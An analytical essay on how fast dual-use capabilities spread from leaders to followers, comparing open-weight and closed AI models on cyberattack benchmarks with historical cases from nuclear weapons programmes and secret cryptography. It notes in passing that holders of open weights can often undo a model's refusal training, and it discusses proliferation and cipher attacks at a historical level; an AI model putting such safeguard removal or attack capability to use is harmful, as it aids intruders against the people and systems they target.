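# How fast dual-use capabilities spread from leaders to followers, and whether open-weight AI models fit the pattern

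## What is a capability lag, and when has a capability diffused?

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and build working attacks on them. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

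An ability of this kind is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate purposes and attack. Finding vulnerabilities in a program, for example, helps engineers fix them and intruders exploit them. Codebreaking and chemical synthesis are also dual-use. Willison (2026) explained on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give the software industry time to prepare. The project's partners went on to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's own post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

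The leader is the first actor to reach a given level of capability, and a follower is any actor that reaches it later. These roles are specific to each skill and level, so a company can lead in one kind of task and follow in another.

How widely an AI capability spreads depends largely on how a follower shares its model. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through a service it controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

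Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds of model, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the difference affects misuse. A developer that runs the service can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users, repair a failed safeguard, or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a copy on somebody else's machine, and the developer cannot recall that copy. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the weights retain that training, but a user who holds them can often undo it with little effort. Many users want this lack of developer control because it lets them run the model without sending the developer their data, adapt it to their own work, and keep using it without anyone changing or discontinuing it.

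### Three delays

People who ask how fast a capability spread often treat three delays as one. Suppose, for example, that an intelligence agency learns in March 2001 to break the cipher in a common make of two-way radio. A foreign intelligence service works out how to do it in March 2004 and keeps quiet. A university group succeeds in September 2005, warns the manufacturer, and posts its program online in March 2006. In March 2008 police arrest burglars who had been using the program to listen to security guards.

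The capability lag is the time from when the leader reaches a level to when a given follower does. It is three years for the foreign service and four and a half for the university group. The access lag is the time from when the leader reaches the level to when outsiders can obtain the capability without the holder's permission, here five years. The use lag is the time from that general availability to documented use in the field, here two years. The access and use lags add up to the seven years between the agency's success and the arrests. The capability lags overlap with the access lag, so they don't add to the total.

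So for the same cipher, it can be true both that the capability took three years to spread and that it took seven. Whether it had diffused by 2005 depends on whom one fears. A government worried about the foreign service would say it had, but the firm that employs the guards would not. The access lag matters most to the firm because it determines how long the firm has to replace the radios before anyone at all can listen. AISI similarly treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who already have the stronger closed systems.

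In these definitions, "without the holder's permission" excludes a closed model on public sale, because its developer can still turn a customer away. A model can therefore reach a level before outsiders have access to it in the strict sense. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On that schedule, Moonshot could still choose its users for up to eleven days. The word "documented" also matters, because burglars whom the police never catch leave no record, so a measured use lag is an upper limit on the real one.

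### Notation and measurement

Let c stand for a level of capability. If the leader reaches it at time T_L(c) and a follower at time T_F(c), then

capability lag = T_F(c) − T_L(c).

A(c) is the date when outsiders can first obtain the capability without permission, and U(c) is the date of the first documented use after that. The access lag is A(c) − T_L(c), and the use lag is U(c) − A(c).

Choosing c is harder than subtracting the dates, because "can break the cipher" might mean breaking it once in a laboratory after a week of computing or breaking it live on an ordinary laptop, and a follower may reach one of these years before the other. Researchers who compare AI models usually define c as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, sets thresholds on most of them at intervals of five percentage points. It measures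 the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's closed o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that the open-weight DeepSeek R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

A lag that starts in September 2024 and ends in January 2025 can be assigned to either month, and the choice affects the trend. At any moment the leader has passed some levels that no follower has reached. For those levels T_F(c) does not exist yet, and the lag is known only to be at least as long as the time already elapsed. If an analyst assigns each lag to the date the leader reached the level, recent months will include only the gaps that closed quickly, and followers will appear to be speeding up. *How far behind are open models?* avoids that bias by using the date the follower caught up. It therefore measures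 the age of the leader's achievements that followers are matching today, not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, which is what defenders would most like to know.

AISI starts with an open-weight model, gives it a set of tasks, finds the earlier closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two release dates. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out four months after its closed match on short cybersecurity tasks, but almost seven months after its match on long simulated attacks against a network. AISI puts less weight on the longer figure because it rests on fewer tests. Even so, one model can have different lags on different tasks. The near-tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos is therefore only one measure of GLM-5.3's lag. On a broader index of cybersecurity tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places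 GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### A gap in time and a gap in score

The gap between leader and follower can be measured in months, by how long ago the leader had the follower's current score, or in points, by the difference between their scores on a given date. The two measures can move in different directions. In the invented figures below, the leader scores 100 in January 2030 and improves faster from 2031, while the follower always matches the leader's score exactly six months later.

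| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in score | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2030 | 105 | 100 | 5 | 6 months |
| January 2031 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 6 months |
| July 2031 | 120 | 110 | 10 | 6 months |
| January 2032 | 135 | 120 | 15 | 6 months |

The follower is still the same number of months behind the leader, but the gap in points has tripled. If the lag stays constant at d months, the score gap at any date equals the leader's gain over the previous d months, so it widens whenever the leader speeds up. The gap in points can grow even while the lag shrinks. If the follower had cut its lag to four months by January 2032, and the leader's score had risen at a steady rate over the preceding six months, the follower would have been 10 points behind, twice the gap of July 2030.

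Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 ECI points. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Using those release dates to convert the gap into time would therefore give a lag about twice as long as Epoch's.

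Points also aren't comparable between editions of an index. Epoch AI had earlier reported a lag of three months and about 7 points, and likened the 7 points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. In the data behind the later estimate, those two models are less than 3 points apart, so the change from 7 to 8 doesn't reliably show whether the gap in score grew. Months are the better unit for comparing AI with older technologies, which have no such index. Points still matter to a defender who wants to know how much stronger the best attacker's tools are today.

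### The claim under test

The claim to test against the historical cases is a formulation made for this comparison, and none of the works cited here states it: a restricted capability becomes generally available at about the time when the fastest follower willing to share it catches up. In the notation above,

A(c) ≈ the smallest T_F(c) among followers willing to share.

The reasoning is that a leader can restrict only its own copy. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, but it could not control Z.ai. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should also go to open-source developers and small security teams. The followers' willingness to share matters more than their number. In the radio example, nothing changed for the public when the foreign service caught up in 2004, but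 everybody had the program six months after the university group caught up in September 2005. Six months is a small error on a lead of four and a half years, but a large one on a lead of five months, which may be the case with AI models. "About" therefore has to mean a delay that is short compared with the lag.

If "willing to share" means whoever ended up sharing, the claim is circular and almost nothing could disprove it. The claim is informative only if we could have identified the willing follower beforehand, for instance by a company's record of publishing its weights or an academic field's habit of publishing its methods.

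The claim can fail in two ways. First, the leader's own tool may leak. If an employee of the agency had put its program on a public website in June 2002, the access lag would have been fifteen months, even though no follower had yet broken the cipher. If someone stole and published a closed model's weights, the effect would be the same, and estimates of how quickly rivals were catching up would not have predicted it.

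Outsiders may also obtain a technology and still be unable to use it. The radio program, for example, might work only with a receiver that takes months of practice to tune, a skill that no manual can teach (tacit knowledge). The access lag would then have ended on paper in March 2006, even though hardly anyone outside the university could listen to anything. This failure is harder to establish than a leak, because a long silence after publication could mean that people couldn't make the program work, had no reason to try, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

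### Hidden starting dates

All these measurements depend on T_L(c), but a leader often has good reason to conceal a dual-use capability. If the agency's archive opens in 2051 and shows that its staff first broke the cipher in 1998, the access lag would rise from five years to eight and every follower's capability lag would rise by three years, while the use lag would not change. Before any word of the agency's work got out, a historian would have taken the university group for the leader and seen no secret lead, and that account will stand if the archive never opens.

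Secret followers cause the opposite error. If the foreign service had succeeded in 2002, its lag was shorter than the record suggests. But the date of public access is usually firm because publication leaves traces, whereas the known date of the leader's first success can only move earlier as papers come to light. Historical estimates of access lags are therefore more likely to be too short than too long. The record also omits leads that are still secret, some of which may be the longest.

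AI developers announce their models, so the dates are better but still not exact. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview existed in two versions, an early one from an internal checkpoint (a copy saved during development) and a much stronger one that went to Anthropic's partners in April. Some evaluators had tested only the early version. Anthropic had therefore reached some of these levels before it announced anything. AISI counts from release to release, which gives the right capability lag only if both developers hold their models back for equally long. If the closed developer waits longer, the true lag is longer than the published one.

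## What makes a capability easy or hard to copy?

Companies rarely keep the workings of a new product to themselves for long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon technical information reached their competitors. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail what a new product or process was, and how it worked, within about a year. If a project takes three years, competitors will typically know about it for at least half that time.

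Knowing how a product works is not enough to make it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traced the spread of ideas through citations and estimated the typical lag between firms at 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. A citation appears only after the second firm has done some work of its own and published it, so part of the difference from Mansfield's figures comes from what the two studies count. Mansfield's figures also come from businesses that have to sell what they make, which lets a rival buy a product and take it apart. Rivals of a codebreaking agency can't do this, because the agency sells nothing.

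Delays between countries are far longer. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* later extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent ones in computing and clean energy, and found an average of 41 years, again with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4% a year, which halves any gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

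These numbers are weak evidence of how hard the technologies were to copy. A country adopts aviation when it buys its first airliners, even if no one there can build one, so a lag of 47 years may reflect low incomes and weak demand more than difficulty in learning the method. The numbers also don't measure how far a technology spreads within a country after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that across 25 major technologies, poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives but falling further behind in how widely people use it.

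### Money, organisation and complexity

An army that buys a new weapon may also have to change whom it recruits, how it trains them and how it fights. According to the adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010), a state or armed group that wants to adopt a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can make such changes. Where money is the obstacle, few actors adopt the innovation and the rest look for substitutes, such as an alliance with someone who has it. Where reorganisation is the obstacle, a rich and well-established force may lag behind a poorer one that has fewer existing practices to change.

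Suicide bombing is a useful test of the theory because it costs little, so whether a group adopts it should depend on how the group is organised. Horowitz measured a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, objected that the management research behind the theory doesn't support that measure, and that a group's size would be a better one. The objection is serious because age and size can give opposite predictions for the same group. Without an agreed way to measure flexibility in advance, researchers can use the theory to explain almost any pattern of adoption afterwards. The theory's predictions about cost are easier to test, because an outsider can usually estimate cost beforehand.

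Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", catching up quickly and cheaply because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that this was once true of weapons but no longer is, because weapons have become much more complex. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American jet fighters, despite globalisation and computer espionage.

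Gilli and Gilli argue that complex systems are harder to copy because they have many more ways to fail. In War on the Rocks, they pointed out that a tiny flaw in a modern aircraft can make the whole system fail or expose it to enemy countermeasures, and that engineers find such flaws only through years of testing. Their main example was engines. In The Washington Post, they wrote that China had not yet produced reliable and powerful turbofans because it had not mastered the materials and processes for machining parts in which a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre matters. They also cited an estimate by the engineers of America's F-117 stealth aircraft that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. An imitator that has done 90% of the work may therefore still face much of the expense. Gilli and Gilli allowed that stolen details of how to produce one material might be decisive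 for a country already in those final stages.

The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepted much of this account for the Soviet Union, whose thefts of Western technology often came to nothing, but argued that China is much better placed. Chinese companies belong to global technology supply chains, and Chinese students and universities take part in research worldwide, which gives China ready access to technology that Soviet spies struggled to find. Factories and graduate schools also teach people by practice, and that could supply what stolen documents leave out. Access to more documents alone wouldn't refute Gilli and Gilli, since they hold that documents were never the main thing missing. The case of jet fighters also may not apply to every capability, because a follower that wants air superiority has to match the leader's aircraft, whereas one that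 wants to do damage may be content with an inferior copy.

### What the blueprints leave out

The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-20th century with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Its best-known application to weapons is a 1995 essay by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, which is also a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). As quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*, they define explicit knowledge as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on impersonally. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be.

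A document takes far less work to copy than to write, but tacit knowledge passes only between people who work side by side for a long time. A follower without such contact has to develop that knowledge again, and MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle to expect doing so to be easier the second time.

Their first evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, badly underestimated their task. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the nuclear physics was in place by the spring of 1943, and the effort went into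 engineering. The team had expected the military to supply a suitable gun for firing two pieces of nuclear material together, but no existing gun would do. Then plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny laboratory samples, and in July 1944 the laboratory had to abandon its plutonium gun for a much harder method, implosion, which uses explosives to compress the metal.

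MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who by the late 1980s had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines. The designers still counted a prediction as pretty good if the explosion's force came within 25% of it. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a simulation to trust, and a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers. Another tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up.

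There are two reasons to discount this testimony somewhat, as MacKenzie and Spinardi did. Some of it came from people who were fighting a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in calling testing indispensable. The witnesses' experience was also with compact, highly refined weapons, which leave little margin for error, while a cruder bomb leaves more. But laboratory staff who supported a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

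The early record of Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Livermore opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Even so, its first two test devices failed in the spring of 1953, one so badly that it left its tower standing, and the laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. This was partly because Livermore tried a new kind of design when it could have copied a proven one. But the first tests by foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded is evidence against the strongest version of their view. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in the CIA's journal, concludes more modestly that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the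 lack is unlikely to stop it. That conclusion fits the record better.

### Three physicists and a library

An experiment that Livermore began in the spring of 1964 seems to suggest the opposite. According to the Nuclear Museum, the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb.

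The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the US government has released about the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to try to design a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, partly because they chose a plutonium implosion design over a simpler uranium gun design that they could have finished much sooner.

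Dobson and Selden completed their draft in December 1966, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. Their drawings were detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

By 1967 a small team could learn from a library much of what Los Alamos had needed a wartime mobilisation to work out. The team's members acknowledged that, unlike Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also unusually able. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

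A paper design leaves most of the work undone. The experiment's own report listed plutonium as the main expense. It assumed a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium, which would typically cost $60 million in the money of the time, and then about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) adds the labour of casting the explosives, shaping the metal and assembling the device without a fatal accident. The experiment tested none of this. Nobody built the bomb either, so the judgment that it would work came from Livermore's experienced designers, and a country attempting its first bomb would have no such people to consult.

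Frank didn't think the experiment had made skill irrelevant. Introducing the briefings on it, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find knowledge and understanding much harder to transfer. He contrasted this with the common postwar belief that the atomic bomb was a secret that could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper.

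### The bomb in numbers

The dates MacKenzie and Spinardi assembled let us separate the time a country spent building its first bomb from the time before it started.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years after the US test | Years from start to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | – | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 7 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 15 | 5 |
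| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 | about 9 |

The capability lags range from 4 to 19 years, but the building times differ much less. France started about ten years into its fifteen-year lag, then took no longer than Britain. Political opposition had held the French back, as had a feeling that only a superpower could manage such a project, which Britain's 1952 nuclear test weakened. China also started about ten years into its nineteen-year lag. A long lag can therefore mean that the follower started late.

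None of the four built its bomb faster than the United States, although all of them knew it could be done and some had a lot of help. The Soviet Union had the most documents to work from. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a September 1944 letter about some 3,000 pages of newly acquired intelligence, and a Soviet physicist's recollection of about 10,000 pages in the safes after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet designers set out to copy it. This let them pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. But Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that it didn't substantially reduce the number of experiments, because his team had to repeat all the same measurements and calculations. He had asked for 70 people but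 needed many times that number.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped compile a manual from memory. They could list the parts of the bomb, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. In 1944 British planners expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of these worked on weapons. It also had to compete with other parts of the British state for skilled staff.

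China got more help with its nuclear industry than with the weapon itself. The Soviet Union promised a prototype bomb in 1957 but didn't deliver it. Its visiting weapons designers hardly spoke, though the Chinese managed to read shredded papers they left behind in 1960. The Soviets also supplied a reactor, design data for a uranium enrichment plant, and training for thousands of engineers. Even with this help, the programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. France seems to have developed its design on its own, although some French scientists had worked on nuclear materials during the war. Its project employed more than 750 people in 1957, excluding those making plutonium, and three times as many two years later.

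The table doesn't separate the time spent developing skill from the time spent producing materials. Each of these countries had to produce its own uranium or plutonium while it designed the weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi warned that nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken if the material had been ready. Pakistan's case comes closer to separating the two. According to Dennis, who relies on news reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This appears to have done little to speed up the programme, whose engineers still had to learn how to build the device.

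Three of the four followers did move from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, compared with seven for the United States. France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones.

Some of the skill also gets built into machines that anyone can buy. At Los Alamos, a group of women with mechanical calculators spent weeks on the arithmetic of implosion. By the mid-1990s, an ordinary buyer could get a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Dennis describes the same change in biology, where copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and now takes a standard machine. But buying equipment didn't remove every obstacle. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought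 furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it was enriching uranium with calutrons, a slow American method from the 1940s. Dennis doubts that Iraq could ever have built many bombs that way.

How long the bomb took to reach outsiders depends on the level of capability being measured. Three good physicists with a library and computers had a workable design on paper by April 1967, so the access lag for a design was less than 22 years. For a working bomb, the access lag has not ended after more than eighty years, because no follower has offered one to anyone who wants it. The nearest thing to an open offer came from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, who apparently promised Libya a complete production system. It doesn't seem to have arrived, and Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have operated it.

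### Six factors

Six factors recur in these explanations, and each can lengthen or shorten a lead by itself:

- Codified knowledge: how much of the method exists in writing or as a program, and who can get hold of it.
- Tacit skill: how much a follower has to relearn by practice, and whether it can instead hire people who have the skill or buy equipment that replaces it.
- Scarce materials or equipment: whether the method needs something that takes years to produce or that others can refuse to sell, such as plutonium or, for an AI developer, large amounts of computing power.
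- Organisation: how many people with different skills have to work together, and how far a user must change its own habits to benefit.
- Demand: whether anyone able to copy the capability wants it enough to begin.
- The cost of one more copy: what the second unit takes once the first one works. After Hiroshima the United States had the design, the staff and the factories, yet by Dennis's account it couldn't have had another uranium bomb before January 1946. A computer program, by contrast, takes seconds to duplicate.

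## How long did secret leads in cryptography last?

A new way of making or breaking codes is mostly an idea. It requires no scarce material such as plutonium, and a good programmer can usually turn a clear description of it into software. Cryptography, the study of codes, therefore shows how long a lead lasts when secrecy is almost its only protection. The leaders have mostly been two government agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Since the 1970s, their followers have included university and company researchers, who usually publish what they find.

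A cipher is a method of scrambling a message, and a key is the secret number that controls the scrambling. Designers assume that an enemy will learn the method, so security has to depend on keeping the key secret. An attacker can always try every key, but each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break a cipher faster than by trying every key.

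For centuries, two people had to share a key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and governments spent heavily on delivering keys safely. Public-key cryptography removed that need. Naked Security's *RSA crypto cracked?* (2023) compares it to a door with one key for locking and a different one for unlocking. The owner publishes the locking key so that anyone can send a message, but only the owner can read it, because nobody can feasibly work out the unlocking key from the locking key.

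### Public-key cryptography: three to seven years

James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, described the idea in a secret report in January 1970. He called it "non-secret encryption" and argued that it was possible in principle, but he had no practical way of doing it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. In January 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a different method, in which two people pass messages back and forth.

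Cocks relied on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. To encrypt the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 to get 64, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. To decrypt it, the recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. The sender needs only the public numbers 3 and 33. Working out the private number 7 requires the two primes. Anyone can find them for 33, but nobody has publicly shown how to find them for a 600-digit product.

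Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in November 1976, in *New Directions in Cryptography*. The paper also gave a way for two strangers to agree on a key while others listen. Suppose the strangers openly choose the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 2³ divided by 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 2⁴ divided by 11, which is 5. The first then divides 5³ by 11, the second divides 8⁴ by 11, and both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 2, 11, 8 and 5, but with large numbers this isn't enough to find the key in any reasonable time.

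In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated the cipher now called RSA. Cocks's cipher is the special case in which the public exponent equals the product of the primes.

GCHQ's lead was therefore six years and ten months on the idea, and three years and five months on a working cipher. Williamson's lead over Diffie and Hellman depends on which of his papers is counted. His paper of January 1974 came two years and ten months before theirs, but it describes a more cumbersome exchange. He wrote up the simpler one, which matches theirs, only in August 1976, three months before their paper, though he had thought of it earlier.

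These are access lags, because they run to publication. The capability lags were shorter. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, worked out a way to agree on a secret key over a public channel in the autumn of 1974, less than five years after Ellis's report. His paper was not published until 1978.

GCHQ did not reveal until December 1997 that it had discovered public-key cryptography first, so for twenty years the public record showed no secret lead. The true lead may be longer than the British papers suggest. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, claimed that his agency had known of public-key cryptography years before academics did, but the NSA has not published a document that proves it.

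The British gained little from being first, and GCHQ had hardly any lead in using the discovery. Naked Security calls the episode a "massively missed opportunity" because the government neither developed the discovery nor published it. Computers of the early 1970s would have run the calculations slowly, and a military network with its own couriers needed the method less than a public network of strangers would.

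### Differential cryptanalysis: about sixteen years

The longest documented lead concerns an attack. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES has a 56-bit key and scrambles each block of data in 16 rounds, each using small substitution tables called S-boxes. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

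Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, presented differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes from round to round. In real ciphers some output differences are more common than others, so the attacker can test guesses at part of the key by checking which guess makes the expected difference appear most often. The method broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer.

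Differential cryptanalysis did much less damage to full DES than to versions with fewer rounds. By 1992 Biham and Shamir could break the full cipher faster than by trying every key, but only if a user encrypted about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which no real user would do. They also found that DES became much weaker when they replaced its S-boxes with random ones. It looked as if the designers had prepared for the attack before anyone published it.

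Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had known of the technique by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The lead over the public was about 16 years, and longer if the NSA had known before IBM did.

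This lead had obvious uses, unlike GCHQ's. FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987, proved very vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. An agency that knew the attack could have broken such ciphers for years while their users thought them safe. It is not publicly known whether the NSA did so.

The delay was probably long partly because few people were competing. In 1974 hardly anyone outside government studied ciphers of this kind, and the main academic conference on cryptography did not begin until 1981. DES may also have slowed the researchers who targeted it, because its designers had already strengthened it against the easiest new attack. This second explanation is harder to test, but weaker ciphers such as FEAL, which appeared later, were broken quickly.

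### Where outsiders were level or ahead

Three years after Biham and Shamir's first paper, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that worked better against DES. It looks for simple equations that connect some bits of a message, its encrypted form and the key. A useful equation holds slightly more often or slightly less often than half the time, and with enough data that bias reveals the key bits. The attacker needs to know the messages but doesn't have to choose them, which makes the data easier to collect. In 1994 Matsui recovered a DES key in 50 days with 12 workstations and about 9 trillion known messages.

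The S-boxes resist differential cryptanalysis far better than they resist Matsui's method. The simplest explanation is that neither IBM nor the NSA knew of his method in 1974. The NSA might have known and let IBM proceed, but then it would have helped fix one weakness in an American standard while leaving a larger one in place. Matsui, an engineer at a private company, was probably level with the agencies or ahead of them on this technique, though only their archives could settle it.

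The NSA led for a time on hash functions. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and digital signatures usually sign the fingerprint, not the file. An attacker who can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, could get a harmless file signed and use the signature on a malicious one. In 1993 the American standards institute, NIST, issued a hash function designed by the NSA, now known as SHA-0. In 1994 the government announced that SHA-0 had a flaw. The corrected version, SHA-1, followed in 1995 and differed by a single operation that shifts bits by one place. The NSA did not explain the flaw.

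In 1998 Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on SHA-0 that found collisions roughly 500,000 times faster than brute force. It failed against SHA-1, so they had very likely found the flaw that the NSA had repaired, about four years after the NSA found it. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack on SHA-1 that was about 2,000 times faster than brute force. The NSA's repair stopped the first attack but not the second, which suggests that in 1995 the NSA knew only some of what academics would learn about hash functions over the next decade.

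The third case is Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in 2012 on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. Flame spread by posing as a Windows update, with a forged certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Forging it required a collision in MD5, an older hash function. Marc Stevens of the Dutch research institute CWI examined the certificate and concluded that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of the collision attack. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame.

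Flame's forged certificate dates from February 2010. Wang and colleagues had published the first MD5 collision in 2004. In 2007, Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the more powerful kind of collision needed for forgery, and in December 2008 an academic team used one to forge a certificate with a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. Flame's makers had clearly done original work in cryptanalysis, but nothing in the record shows that they could forge a certificate before the academics did. They succeeded because Microsoft was still using MD5 in one of its licensing services.

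| Technique | Earliest documented secret knowledge | First publication by outsiders | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970, GCHQ | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Working public-key cipher | November 1973, GCHQ | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Public agreement on a key | January 1974, GCHQ (simpler form August 1976) | November 1976 | 2 years 10 months (3 months) |
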